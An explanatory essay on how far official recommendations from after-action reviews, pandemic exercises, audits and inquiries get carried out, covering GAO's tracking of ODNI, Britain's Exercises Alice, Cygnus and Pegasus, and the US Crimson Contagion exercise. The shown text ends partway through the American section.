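# Do after-action reviews change institutions? How often official recommendations are followed, and what this means for AI safety

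## What after-action reviews are, and how their results are counted

An after-action review is a structured examination of a past event or exercise, covering what people meant to happen, what happened, why, and what to change. An exercise is a rehearsal of an emergency, through discussion or role-play, meant to expose gaps in plans. The US Army developed the method in the 1970s for units in training, and hospitals, aviation and the fire services have since adopted it. Governments use the same term, or similar ones, for reviews of epidemics, transport disasters and failures of care.

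Most official reviews end in recommendations, each addressed to the person or body that ought to act on it. Whether these addressees do act matters in practice to anyone who writes recommendations, including those who now advise governments and AI companies on AI safety.

### From the US Army to the hospital ward

Before the 1970s, an Army unit that finished a field exercise received a "performance critique". Umpires judged the outcome of a mock assault from factors such as numbers, speed and noise, and the senior umpire later lectured the unit on its errors. Soldiers often resented the lecture and doubted the verdict. *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999) recounts that the after-action review, which replaced the critique, borrowed from S. L. A. Marshall, an Army historian of World War II who questioned soldiers as a group straight after a battle. The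 review also depended on better measurement. From 1973, soldiers trained with telescopes on their rifles and numbers on their helmets, and later with lasers, so a hit no longer rested on an umpire's opinion.

In the Army's version, a trainer who watched the exercise leads the discussion by asking questions, and the unit's members work out what happened, why, and how to do better. This takes a platoon 30 to 45 minutes and a battalion about two hours. Morrison and Meliza give an invented example in which a tank platoon fails to cover a second platoon, which the enemy then destroys on open ground. In the discussion, the company finds that the first platoon reached its position late and settles on a way to coordinate movement with covering fire in future. Typical remedies are a change to the unit's standing procedures or more practice at basic drills. Current guidance from the Army's Training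 Management Directorate, announced in *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025), adds sharing lessons with other units.

Even the Army was slow to accept after-action reviews. According to the Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews* (2023), the Army's chief of staff estimated that line officers took a decade to accept them fully, and the Gulf War was the turning point.

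Much later, in 2022, NHS England allowed hospitals to hold an after-action review instead of a formal investigation after some patient safety incidents. Staff answer four questions: what they expected, what happened, why the two differed, and what they learnt. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates safety failures in English healthcare. Its *After Action Review* (2025) describes these reviews as now the most common response to incidents in many NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals. HSSIB also warns that badly run reviews are linked to increased blame.

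### Exercise reports, inquiries, audits and accident investigations

Reviews of larger failures differ from the Army's model in who asks for them and in what the reviewers can do.

An exercise report describes what a rehearsal revealed. The department or agency that ran the exercise usually commissions the report, and can often decide whether anyone outside can read it. The report has no legal force.

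In Britain, a public inquiry is an investigation set up by ministers and run by an independent chair, often a judge. Under the Inquiries Act 2005, the chair can require people to testify and hand over documents, but cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability. The inquiry reports publicly and then normally closes.

An audit examines how a public body spends its money or runs its programmes. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) does this for Congress, and spent 96% of its audit effort in fiscal year 2025 on work that Congress had requested or mandated, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report 2025* (2026). GAO cannot make an agency comply, but Congress can by holding hearings, withholding funds or writing a recommendation into law, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). GAO is also a follow-up body, meaning an organisation that outlasts the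 review and checks what became of its recommendations. GAO does this at least once a year.

Accident investigators look for the causes of a crash or similar event to prevent another. They normally work for a standing agency with a general legal duty to investigate, so nobody has to commission each case. They can usually secure wreckage, records and testimony, but a separate regulator makes the rules.

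None of these reviewers can order an addressee to carry out a recommendation.

### Acceptance, implementation and effect

Official statements often conflate the acceptance, implementation and effect of a recommendation. Acceptance means that the addressee says it agrees with the recommendation and intends to act on it. Implementation means that the addressee has carried out the recommended action, whether or not the action achieved its purpose. Effect is the resulting change in safety or performance.

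Feeding tubes in English hospitals show that each can be true without the next. A nasogastric tube runs through the nose to the stomach. If it enters a lung instead and nobody notices before feeding starts, the patient can die. NHS Improvement (2019) dates official recognition of the danger to 2005 and lists three further national alerts between 2011 and 2013. Hospitals still reported 95 incidents between September 2011 and March 2016. A new alert, NHS England's *Nasogastric tube misplacement* (2016), then directed trust boards to check whether their hospitals had put the earlier alerts into practice.

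HSSIB's *Placement of nasogastric tubes* examines a case from December 2018, in which a 26-year-old cyclist with a head injury received about 1,450 ml of liquid feed into his lungs. He survived. The investigators found that trusts' policies generally reflected the national guidance, so the trusts had in effect accepted it. The hospital had not fully implemented it, however, because it still held several kinds of acidity test strip, including uncertified ones that the guidance required trusts to remove. Staff did carry out the main recommended check, testing the acidity of fluid drawn up through the tube, but the result wrongly indicated that the tube was in the stomach, so the check did not prevent the harm. Poor light or the wrong strip may have spoilt the reading, and one could therefore argue that the hospital had only partly implemented the check. But HSSIB also judged the test itself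 potentially unreliable, and if it is, perfect compliance would still leave some patients at risk.

### The evidence that debriefs improve teams

Researchers usually call the small-group form of the after-action review a debrief, and they have tested it many times. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), carried out a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies. It covered 31 studies with 46 separate samples. Every study measured performance, by simulator scores, hospital records, expert ratings or participants' ratings of themselves, and compared results with and without a debrief. The average effect was d = 0.67, where

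d = (mean with debrief − mean without debrief) / standard deviation.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli express this as an improvement of about 25%. Their percentages match a shift in percentile, not a percentage rise in scores. With d = 0.67, the average debriefed participant does as well as someone at about the 75th percentile of the comparison group, 25 percentile points above the middle.

Some of the larger numbers in the study depend heavily on three samples with very large effects. Without them, the average falls to 0.54. Much of the apparent benefit of matching the measure to the debrief's aim also comes from these samples. Debriefs that aimed to improve a whole team showed d = 1.20 when researchers measured the team's performance and 0.41 when they measured individuals, but the 1.20 includes two of the three extreme samples and falls to 0.55 without them. Effects were also much larger on subjective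 ratings (1.07) than on objective measures (0.58), and many of the included studies did not assign participants at random.

The basic finding has held up in a larger sample. Keiser and Arthur (2020), in *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the after-action review (or debrief)*, pooled 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found an average effect size (d) of 0.79 across several criteria for judging training. A decent debrief seems to help the people who take part in it.

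Generalizing from these studies to ministries and companies is much less safe. Of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 samples, 40 came from simulations. The average team had about five members, and the average session lasted 18 minutes. More importantly, the people who found a fault in these studies could easily fix it themselves at the next attempt. In a government, the reviewer finds the fault, but somebody else has to provide the money, change the rule or give up the responsibility, often with the consent of a third department.

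For example, in 2014 GAO recommended that the Director of National Intelligence develop performance measures for the process of revoking security clearances, in consultation with the secretaries of defense and homeland security. The director's office agreed, but the recommendation was still open eleven years later, when GAO (2025) published its annual list of open recommendations to the director.

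Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also restricted their analysis to studies in which participants worked things out for themselves and the purpose was not punitive. They excluded cases where somebody else simply told people how to improve, which is what an inquiry or an audit does. They required a non-punitive purpose because people who expect punishment become defensive and share less information, and a minister before a public inquiry has good reason to expect punishment. The figure of 0.67 is therefore not even a rough estimate of what inquiries and audits achieve.

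The Army is a very large institution, and it did change, but the change took a decade and was backed by a chain of command, which few civilian reviewers have.

### What an implementation rate depends on

For institutions, the usual evidence is the implementation rate, which is the share of a set of recommendations that somebody has judged implemented. This rate can vary greatly depending on which recommendations are counted, when they are judged and who judges them.

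The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, makes a good worked example because GAO publishes the parts of the sum. Between July 2011 and 15 September 2025, GAO made 122 recommendations to the director. By the latter date ODNI had implemented 72, GAO had closed 6 for other reasons, and 44 remained open. So:

- 72 / 122 = 59% of all recommendations
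- 72 / (72 + 6) = 92% of closed recommendations

Both figures are correct, but the second makes ODNI's record look better than it is because of how GAO closes recommendations. GAO closes a recommendation when the agency has done everything necessary, or when the recommendation no longer applies, for example because the programme has ended. It does not close one because the agency disagrees or refuses to act, although until July 2023 it also closed some after enough time had passed. Most unimplemented recommendations therefore stay open, and a rate that excludes open recommendations will almost inevitably be high. The 59% figure makes ODNI's record look worse than it is, because it counts a recommendation made a few months earlier as not implemented and gives no credit for six open recommendations that ODNI had partly addressed.

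The date of the count matters as much. GAO (2023) counted 98 recommendations to the director, 63 of them not fully implemented, so ODNI had fully implemented 36% at most. A year later, GAO (2024) reported an implementation rate of 58%.

| What the rate covers | Date | ODNI's rate |
|---|---|---|
| All recommendations since 2011 | September 2023 | at most 36% (35 of 98) |
| All recommendations since 2011 | September 2024 | 58% (63 of 108) |
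| All recommendations since 2011 | September 2025 | 59% (72 of 122) |
| Closed recommendations only | September 2025 | 92% (72 of 78) |
| All, with partly addressed items as successes | September 2025 | 64% (78 of 122) |
| Recommendations from 2011–2013 | September 2025 | 100% (20 of 20) |
| Recommendations since 2014 | September 2025 | 51% (52 of 102) |
| GAO's four-year measure | fiscal year 2024 | 54% |
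| GAO's five-year measure | fiscal year 2025 | 48% |

Part of the spread in implementation rates comes from the age of the recommendations. ODNI has implemented all 20 of its recommendations from 2011 to 2013, and about half of those since. GAO's government-wide rate rose from 70% to 77% in the year it lengthened its window from four years to five. Based on GAO's historical data, the extra year alone probably adds about four points. But ODNI's rate fell over the same change. A longer window does not guarantee a higher rate, because the measure also moves to a different batch of recommendations.

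The number of recommendations an agency accepts is a poor substitute for any of these counts. ODNI agreed wholly or partly with 64 of the 122 recommendations, disagreed with 3 and sent no comments on 55. In September 2025, only 7 of the 64 were still open, compared with 37 of the 55 without comments. So at least 15 of the 72 implemented recommendations never had ODNI's written agreement, and a count of acceptances would have missed them. ODNI did complete a larger share of the recommendations it agreed with, but the age of the recommendations may explain much of the difference. The unclassified open recommendations without comments date from 2022 and 2024.

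Who judges whether a recommendation has been followed also varies. GAO decides whether an agency has done enough. It has some stake in the result, because the government-wide rate is one of its own performance measures, with a target of 80%, though it reported missing that target in 2025. NHS trusts, by contrast, declare their own compliance with national safety alerts. *An organisation losing its memory?*, a study by the charity Action against Medical Accidents (AvMA), reports that some trusts had to change alerts from compliant back to non-compliant after new incidents, without which the original entries might well have stood.

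Finally, a plain count gives every recommendation the same weight, so an agency can raise its rate by starting with the easy ones. On ODNI's list, for example, an open item for guidance on whether officials may contact a person's previous agency about a security clearance counts as much as one for a plan to ensure that the computer systems used in vetting contain complete and accurate information.

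GAO tries to correct for this by marking some recommendations as priorities. Since 2022 it has given 29 of its recommendations to ODNI that status, and by September 2025 ODNI had implemented 14 of them, or 48%. GAO picks priorities from recommendations that are still open, which leaves out anything ODNI finished quickly, so this rate doesn't show that ODNI neglects important matters in particular. GAO can also withdraw priority status. Between May 2025 and July 2026, the number of open priority recommendations to ODNI fell from 14 to 6 because ODNI implemented one, while GAO withdrew priority status from eight others and added one new one.

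## Britain's pandemic exercises of 2016 and what was done about them

In 2016 the British government rehearsed two outbreaks. Exercise Alice, in February, simulated the arrival of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a deadly coronavirus disease. Exercise Cygnus, in October, simulated a severe influenza pandemic. Covid-19, another coronavirus disease, reached Britain a little over three years later, so there is a record of how far the government had acted on the findings by the time it needed them.

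Much of that record is public because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Baroness Hallett, obtained internal documents and sworn testimony. The Inquiry's first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (Hallett, 2024), concluded that Britain had been badly prepared for any catastrophic emergency, although many people in 2019 thought it was one of the best-prepared countries in the world.

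In June 2003, after Britain's first case of SARS (an earlier coronavirus disease), officials held Exercise Shipshape. It produced warnings about contact tracing, quarantine, health checks at the border, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and care homes. Most of these subjects came up again in the two exercises of 2016.

Exercises did sometimes lead to action. In March 2015 the health service tested whether four specialist hospitals could treat several Ebola patients at once, and found that they would struggle. Shortly afterwards, health officials set up a programme for dangerous infectious diseases, which added four treatment centres for airborne infections, with two beds each. Hallett counts the programme as a notable success, but only for small outbreaks.

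### Exercise Alice

The Department of Health commissioned Exercise Alice to explore how England would handle a "large-scale" outbreak of MERS. In the scenario, three patients arrive at hospital with symptoms, and the outbreak grows to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. Participants came from the department, NHS England and Public Health England, the agency then responsible for infectious disease control. Officials from Wales and Scotland observed.

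The participants asked how South Korea had handled its own MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people and took travellers' temperatures at the border. They discussed whether Britain should ask or compel exposed people to stay at home, whether hotels could house them, and what the law allowed. One suggestion was voluntary isolation at home, with daily contact from health protection specialists.

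Alice ended with 12 actions. Three of them would matter in 2020:

- develop a diagnostic test for MERS, with a plan for scaling up capacity
- write a briefing paper on the South Korean outbreak
- compare the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation for different kinds of contact

As the commissioning body, the Department of Health was responsible for assigning each action to someone, but it never did so. Sir Christopher Wormald, the department's most senior official from May 2016, told the Inquiry that staff had partly pursued some of the actions but had not completed them all. The unfinished actions included the briefing paper and the planning for quarantine.

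At a board meeting in September 2016, the department's leaders recognised that tracking or quarantining thousands of people would raise "significant issues". But officials had put a project on East Asian quarantine methods on hold while they decided which work to prioritise, and it was still on hold in 2020.

Exercise Alice failed because it did not say who should carry out each action, so no official had to agree to an action, refuse it or explain later why it was unfinished.

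### Exercise Cygnus

Cygnus was much bigger, with more than 950 people taking part over three days. They came from the Department of Health and 12 other departments, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, the health services, six prisons, and 8 of the 42 local resilience forums, where councils, emergency services and other local bodies plan together for emergencies. The exercise began in the seventh week of an imagined flu pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths. Participants acted out four meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

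Public Health England's report on the exercise contained four main findings and 22 detailed lessons. One of the main findings was that Britain's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient" for the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. Among the more specific problems were these:

- The NHS, the social care system and the services that handle deaths could not expand quickly enough.
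- Organisations had planned in isolation from one another.
- Few participants understood what an illness affecting half the population would do to the country.
- People relied on their memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which had been mild, and did not consult the plans.
- The NHS intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would then need a great deal of support.

### The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board

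In February 2017 a ministerial subcommittee of the National Security Council discussed pandemic flu, which the prime minister, Theresa May, called the greatest risk the country faced. According to Hallett, nobody at the meeting mentioned the finding that Britain's plans were insufficient.

But the ministers noticed that Cygnus had neglected how to stop people catching the disease. They agreed that the government should consider encouraging non-essential workers to stay at home, since this could slow transmission. They also wanted planning to cover several kinds of pandemic, and wanted officials to look at "more radical measures" for controlling the spread.

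To carry the work forward, the subcommittee had a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board set up in March 2017, with officials from the Cabinet Office and the Department of Health as joint chairs. The board's work plan of April 2017 covered:

- reorganising healthcare during a pandemic, including rules for deciding whom to treat
- adult social care in England
- the handling of excess deaths
- staff absence in critical sectors such as transport and food
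- draft emergency legislation
- public communications
- work with the local resilience forums

The plan left out all three of the ministers' points about transmission and scenarios, which Hallett calls "important omissions". This also affected later work, because officials measured the board's progress against a list that didn't include those points.

The board had meant to finish the remaining work by early 2018 but soon fell behind. In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, warned the National Security Adviser of "a lack of resource committed to the programme". In April 2018 Jeremy Hunt, the health secretary, and David Lidington, the Cabinet Office minister, wrote to their colleagues on the subcommittee that a lot had been achieved but more remained to be done, and promised another update in early 2019. The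 subcommittee never met after February 2017.

Matt Hancock, who replaced Hunt in July 2018, told the Inquiry that he had found his briefing on Cygnus reassuring, because "there was a structure, a resourced structure to make it happen". Less than a year before Hancock took office, Hammond had reported that the programme lacked resources.

By November 2018 the government was preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal, in case that happened, under the name Operation Yellowhammer. Hammond told the readiness board that this work had grown considerably and would keep growing. The chair reminded members that prioritising one thing should not mean neglecting others. The board then did not meet for a year. In January 2019 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat paused everything except Yellowhammer and a few essential tasks.

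When the board met again in November 2019, its members recognised the need to "re-invigorate" it. It next met on 23 January 2020, when the new coronavirus was already spreading in China.

### How many lessons the four governments completed

A government progress table from June 2020, three years and eight months after Exercise Cygnus, shows 14 of the exercise's 22 lessons as incomplete, so 8 (36%) had been implemented. By January 2020 officials had drafted the emergency bill and done some of the work on excess deaths, but they had not finished planning for extra capacity in health and social care or reviewing the 2011 national flu strategy.

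In Scotland the proportions were reversed, with 8 of the 22 incomplete when the pandemic struck, a completion rate of 64%. The Scottish count is for a slightly earlier date, so extra time doesn't explain Scotland's lead. Scotland may have started from a better position. David Alexander and Bruce Mann, the Inquiry's expert witnesses on risk management, noted that the Scottish and Welsh governments, unlike the UK government, had pursued pandemic preparedness between 2012 and 2016.

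Scotland completed 14 of the 22 lessons, but the eight unfinished ones included expanding social care capacity, checking that protective equipment fitted the staff who would wear it, updating pandemic guidance and refreshing the 2011 strategy. A country could therefore complete most of the lessons and still lack much of what it would need. The Scottish board also did not meet from November 2018 to June 2019, because officials were unavailable or were working on Operation Yellowhammer.

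Wales and Northern Ireland finished less work than they had planned. Welsh officials appear to have decided to wait until the UK board had updated the 2011 strategy, so the board's delay held up their work too. Northern Ireland, which had no governing executive between 2017 and 2020, paused its review of health and social care capacity throughout 2019 to work on Yellowhammer. An internal email that November described the overall position of its civil contingencies branch as "dire".

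### Why the work stalled

Hallett attributes the inaction to competition for resources, bureaucracy, the loss of institutional memory, and a lack of openness. The evidence is much better for some of these causes than for others.

Competition for resources is the best documented. Hammond described a fairly small standing team that had to set other work aside whenever emergencies piled up. Roger Hargreaves, who later directed the COBR unit, counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that had forced the Cabinet Office to change its priorities. Yellowhammer was an extreme case of this common problem. The team will usually put off pandemic planning because, unlike almost every other demand on it, a pandemic has no set date.

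But Brexit alone cannot explain the failure. The programme was short of resources by August 2017 and had missed its deadline by early 2018, months before the board stopped meeting. Even earlier, the department had not assigned Alice's actions to anyone. Hallett concludes that the Cygnus work would have been late "whether Operation Yellowhammer intervened or not".

Ministers told the Inquiry that preparing for Brexit had also helped. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, said it had made the country "match fit" for Covid-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy. Michael Gove, who was mainly responsible for no-deal planning, agreed. Other evidence showed that officials understood supply chains better, had built closer relationships with industry and had increased stocks of critical medicines.

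These benefits were real, so not all the diverted effort was lost to pandemic preparedness. But they hardly overlapped with the work that the government paused. Being able to redeploy civil servants helps in almost any crisis, but it does not provide a care home strategy or a plan for quarantine. The reply is strongest on medicines and weakest on social care, the area that officials had flagged most consistently.

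Hallett uses "bureaucracy" to mean that officials created processes to deal with problems and then treated the processes as solutions. They wrote long plans that they often failed to update, and used jargon and euphemism that disguised unfinished tasks. Hancock's comfort in the existence of a structure fits this description well. Some of her argument restates the inaction without explaining it. Her point about blurred responsibility is more useful, and border health is the clearest example.

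In 2017 Public Health England reviewed its services at ports. It found that responsibility for health at the border lay with several bodies, including itself, Border Force, local councils and the NHS, and that no document described how they should work together. Public Health England and others then wrote down who did what. The health department did not agree to a programme of emergency plans, exercises and quarantine facilities at ports until November 2019, and the pandemic arrived before it was complete.

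Hallett's third cause, lost institutional memory, fits Cygnus less well. Frequent staff changes can make an organisation lose what it has learnt, and the health secretary did change in 2018. But the people at the centre of the work stayed throughout. Hammond ran the emergency planning unit from August 2016 to August 2020, and Wormald led the health department from before Cygnus until after Covid-19 arrived. Lost memory fits Alice somewhat better, since Wormald took up his post three months after that exercise. Claas Kirchhelle, an expert witness on the history of public health, told the Inquiry that the structural weaknesses were well known by 2020, although he too blamed a selective official memory for the failure to act on them.

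Hallett is most cautious about the lack of openness, calling it only "a possible cause". The government kept both exercises largely out of public view. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only after another body went to court in 2020, and did not learn of Alice until autumn 2022. The Royal College of Nursing and private care home providers could not learn from Cygnus either. Mark Lloyd, the association's chief executive, said that knowing about issues such as quarantine "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning".

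Lloyd was speaking with hindsight, and the distribution list for the Cygnus report included every local resilience forum, so the government had not intended to shut local planners out entirely. Publishing the report would not have provided money or staff, but it might have led someone outside government to ask in 2018 why the work was late, a question no minister seems to have pursued persistently.

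### How much full implementation would have helped in 2020

Hallett concludes that Britain would have been "far better prepared" for Covid-19 if it had acted on the lessons of all its past exercises and had a reformed system of regular exercises and ministerial oversight. The case is weaker that acting on the lessons of Cygnus alone would have made such a difference.

Cygnus began in the seventh week of the simulated pandemic, so participants could not practise stopping or suppressing the virus at the start. It covered only influenza. Before 2020, no exercise in any of the four nations rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or a lockdown. If the government had implemented all 22 lessons, it would have been better at looking after the sick, handling deaths and supporting care homes, but probably not much better at preventing infections.

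Social care was the area most likely to have benefited from a finished plan. Andrew Goodall, the Welsh government's most senior official, told the Inquiry that the sector's capacity was perhaps the most significant concern, because it was directly a matter of life and death in care homes. Cygnus had shown in 2016 that moving hospital patients into social care would require support that planners had not arranged. A finished plan would have helped, but far less than spare capacity, which requires a spending decision even after an exercise has revealed a shortage of beds and staff. Dame Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer until 2019, said it had been known for more than a decade that the NHS ran at full capacity every winter.

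Exercise Alice was closer to what happened in 2020, because it involved a coronavirus and raised questions about testing, quarantine and border screening. In September 2020 the Department of Health and Social Care accepted in its own review that a fuller understanding of Asian countries' responses "might have enabled us to start to build testing systems earlier". South Korea, which had expanded its laboratories and isolation beds after MERS, was quickly finding and isolating cases in January 2020.

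But Alice was a small exercise, and it tested a small system. Public Health England used "large scale" to mean a few hundred cases. Its chief executive, Duncan Selbie, said that mass testing and mass contact tracing had never been part of its plans. A plan written in 2016 to scale up a MERS test for an outbreak of 50 cases would probably have produced a laboratory network far too small for Covid-19. Two of the other relevant actions were only to produce documents. The documents' value would have depended on whether anyone who read about South Korea then persuaded the government to pay for something similar.

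In February 2017 ministers asked for work on whether keeping non-essential workers at home would slow a pandemic, and what more radical measures might work. The readiness board left this work out, which may have been the biggest missed opportunity. On 23 March 2020 the government ordered most people to stay at home, a step Hallett describes as "hitherto unimaginable". Three years of study might not have changed that decision, but officials would have had estimates of the harm it would cause and some idea of how to carry it out.

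Hallett also criticises officials for never considering the two exercises together. Cygnus had the scale of a pandemic and Alice had a disease other than flu, but no one in the health department or Public Health England combined them to ask how Britain might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic. Officials could have carried out every recommendation from Cygnus without answering that question.

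### The Inquiry's recommendations and the government's response

The Inquiry made ten recommendations in July 2024. Several respond quite precisely to what had gone wrong, as the full text in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* shows. The four governments should together hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering every stage from the first outbreak to repeated waves. After any civil emergency exercise, and unless national security prevents it, each government should:

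- publish a report within three months of the exercise's conclusion
- publish an action plan within six months, stating which body will take each step
- keep the documents in a single online archive open to everyone involved in emergency planning

The requirement to name a responsible body would have exposed the fault in Exercise Alice within six months. Other recommendations include a single Cabinet-level committee on emergencies, outside experts to challenge official plans, and reports to each legislature at least every three years on which recommendations the government has accepted and how far it has carried them out.

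The Inquiry's tenth recommendation was to create an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness and assess it across the country, with an interim version in place within 12 months. The government refused. Because the Inquiry will close, this body was the closest thing it recommended to a permanent means of follow-up. The body's proposed duties did not explicitly include checking old recommendations, but it could hardly have assessed preparedness without looking at them. Ministers and officials, who let the Cygnus work fall behind, therefore remain the main judges of whether they have done enough.

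The government also still assigns each kind of emergency to a lead department, although the Inquiry wanted to abolish this arrangement and have the Cabinet Office lead instead. In December 2025, a health minister confirmed in answer to a parliamentary question that the health department still leads on pandemics (Dalton, 2025, *Disease Control*).

There has been some progress on other recommendations. By June 2025, the UK Government (2025) had marked as closed the Inquiry's recommendation for reports to legislatures at least every three years. The Inquiry had made that recommendation less than a year earlier, so the government could not yet have shown that it would keep to that schedule. A follow-up body would normally want to see the second report before closing such a recommendation.

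The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's own monitoring procedure checks whether institutions reply to its recommendations more than whether they carry them out. Institutions have six months to publish what they will do about a recommendation and when. If an institution doesn't, the Inquiry writes to it, then again more urgently. In a third letter the Inquiry expresses disappointment, and it announces publicly that it has written. Finally, it asks the institution for its reasons and publishes the answer. An institution that promises action by the deadline and then does nothing would receive none of these letters.

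To track implementation, the procedure relies on progress updates from the four governments every May and November, starting in November 2026. The UK government publishes its results on an online dashboard, which it redesigned for the November 2026 update, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025).

Campaigners have begun a count of their own. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK's *Why we’ve launched the Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* gives their assessment in September 2026 of the UK government's response to 36 recommendations from the Inquiry's first three reports:

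| Families' rating, September 2026 | Recommendations | Share of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| On track | 11 | 31% |
| Moderate progress | 13 | 36% |
| Little progress | 6 | 17% |
| Rejected | 6 | 17% |

This is not an implementation rate, because "on track" can describe unfinished work. It also doesn't separate out the ten recommendations on preparedness. The third report appeared only in March 2026, so some ratings cover a few months of work at most. The families have an interest in pressing the government, and the government has an interest in reporting success, so it is useful to have both counts. The refusals are the part of the table least likely to change with time, because those recommendations won't be implemented unless ministers reconsider.

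### Exercise Pegasus

The government has carried out the recommendation to hold a large exercise. Exercise Pegasus simulated the emergence, containment and mitigation of a pandemic on three main days, 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025. In a statement beforehand, republished by the website Parallel Parliament (2025), ministers described it as the largest pandemic simulation in British history. Every government department, the devolved governments and representatives of the local resilience forums were due to take part.

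Pegasus corrected two of the main faults in Cygnus. According to a later statement on Parallel Parliament, the disease was a new enterovirus from a fictional island, so participants could not simply use a flu plan. They also rehearsed containment, which Cygnus had skipped by starting in the seventh week. The exercise also let planners revisit old weaknesses. In July 2025 the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025) progress update said that Scotland was developing a pandemic plan for social care to test during Pegasus.

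Some of the findings reached policy quickly. The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* draws on early results from the exercise and replaces the 2011 flu strategy. It was published on 25 March 2026, according to *Pandemic Preparedness strategy published* (2026), a notice from the Association of Directors of Public Health. That was less than five months after the live phases ended, but more than nine years after Cygnus. Revising the 2011 strategy had been one of the tasks left unfinished after Cygnus.

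The strategy also covers more than flu. Healthcare Management's *Government publishes £1bn Pandemic Strategy* lists better disease surveillance and more capacity to offer testing to the whole population among the measures. The strategy runs to 2030, so most of it is still only planned. The readiness board had a work plan too, and the test will be whether this strategy keeps its money and staff when the next urgent problem arrives.

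The full findings have been slower to appear. In *Disease Control*, a parliamentary answer of 18 November, Dalton (2025) said that live participation had ended on 5 November and promised a report "in due course". In January 2026 the government told the House of Lords that a final phase on recovery would follow in the summer and the report "this winter" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The March strategy specified winter 2026. By early December 2026 the report did not appear to have been published.

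Whether this breaks the Inquiry's three-month rule depends on when Pegasus concluded. If it concluded when live participation ended, the report was due by 5 February 2026 and the action plan by 5 May. If it concluded with the recovery phase, the government had longer, but if that phase finished by the end of August as planned, the report was due by the end of November. The government could still meet its own promise of a winter report. A separate report on the first three phases, published without waiting for the fourth, would have met the deadline and let councils, care providers and Parliament compare the new strategy with the weaknesses the exercise had exposed.

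## American pandemic exercises and warnings before 2020

In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rehearsed a flu pandemic in a series of events called Crimson Contagion. The last event ended five months before the country confirmed its first case of Covid-19, so American officials had far less time to act on the findings than British officials had after Exercise Cygnus. But the Americans had a decade or more to act on two older warnings, about disease surveillance and stockpiled respirators.

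### The Crimson Contagion exercise

The Crimson Contagion series began in January 2019 with a discussion inside HHS. Officials from Chicago and Illinois held another in April, and federal agencies met for a seminar in May. The main exercise ran from 13 to 16 August. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), it involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private organisations, as well as the White House National Security Council.

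In the scenario, tourists in China catch a new strain of H7N9 bird flu and fly home with it. The virus spreads easily between people, and the first American case appears in Chicago. The government has some H7N9 vaccine, but it doesn't match the new strain and can serve only as a priming dose. Forecasts for the United States are 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospital admissions and 586,000 deaths.

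The exercise's scenario began 47 days after the first American case, so it skipped containment, as Cygnus had. The report treats diagnostic tests mainly as another supply that could run short. In 2020, testing was among the first things to fail. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the part of HHS that tracks and controls disease, sent out faulty test kits, and by the end of February it had tested fewer than 1,200 people.

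The Democratic majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee published those figures in a review in late 2022. They were judging a Republican administration, but they also blamed earlier administrations and Congress.

### What the exercise found, and what happened in 2020

Federal plans named HHS as the lead agency in a flu pandemic, but HHS could not assign tasks to other departments and had no money to pay them. An older presidential directive made the Secretary of Homeland Security the lead in domestic emergencies. Some participants thought HHS led the whole response, while others thought it led only on health and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) handled everything else. On the second day, FEMA sent the White House its own briefing, which differed in places from the one from HHS.

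Leadership of the federal response changed repeatedly in 2020. HHS led at first, then Vice President Mike Pence took over the White House task force on 26 February. On 18 March President Trump ordered FEMA to take charge, although FEMA had never led the response to an infectious disease and no pandemic plan provided for it to do so. A FEMA official told the Senate committee's staff about "reorganizing the government in two hours".

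On funding, HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion as soon as a pandemic flu strain appeared. Its emergency funds held little, and extra money from Congress could take more than two months to arrive. In 2020 Congress acted much faster, and more of the delay came before the administration's request than after it. The health secretary, Alex Azar, said he had told the White House budget office in early February that HHS would need a large sum, but the administration did not ask Congress until 24 February. Trump signed an $8.3 billion package eleven days later, on 6 March.

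HHS also thought a president was unlikely to declare a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act, which gives access to FEMA's disaster fund. Presidents had almost never used the law for disease. Trump made such a declaration on 13 March 2020, so the need for a president to decide was a bigger obstacle than the law.

The findings on supplies were the most accurate. The country could not make enough vaccines, protective equipment or syringes, and HHS expected other countries to keep their own stocks. Participants did not know whether they could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to compel manufacturers to help. One state requested its full allocation of ventilators and had no plan for what to do when HHS refused.

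In March 2020 the federal government distributed its stock of protective equipment by population rather than need. New Jersey received less than 5% of the N95 respirators it had requested, while North Dakota received more than 73,000 without requesting any. (An N95 is a close-fitting mask that filters out airborne particles.) The government signed its first large contracts for more respirators on 21 March, and deliveries did not start until May.

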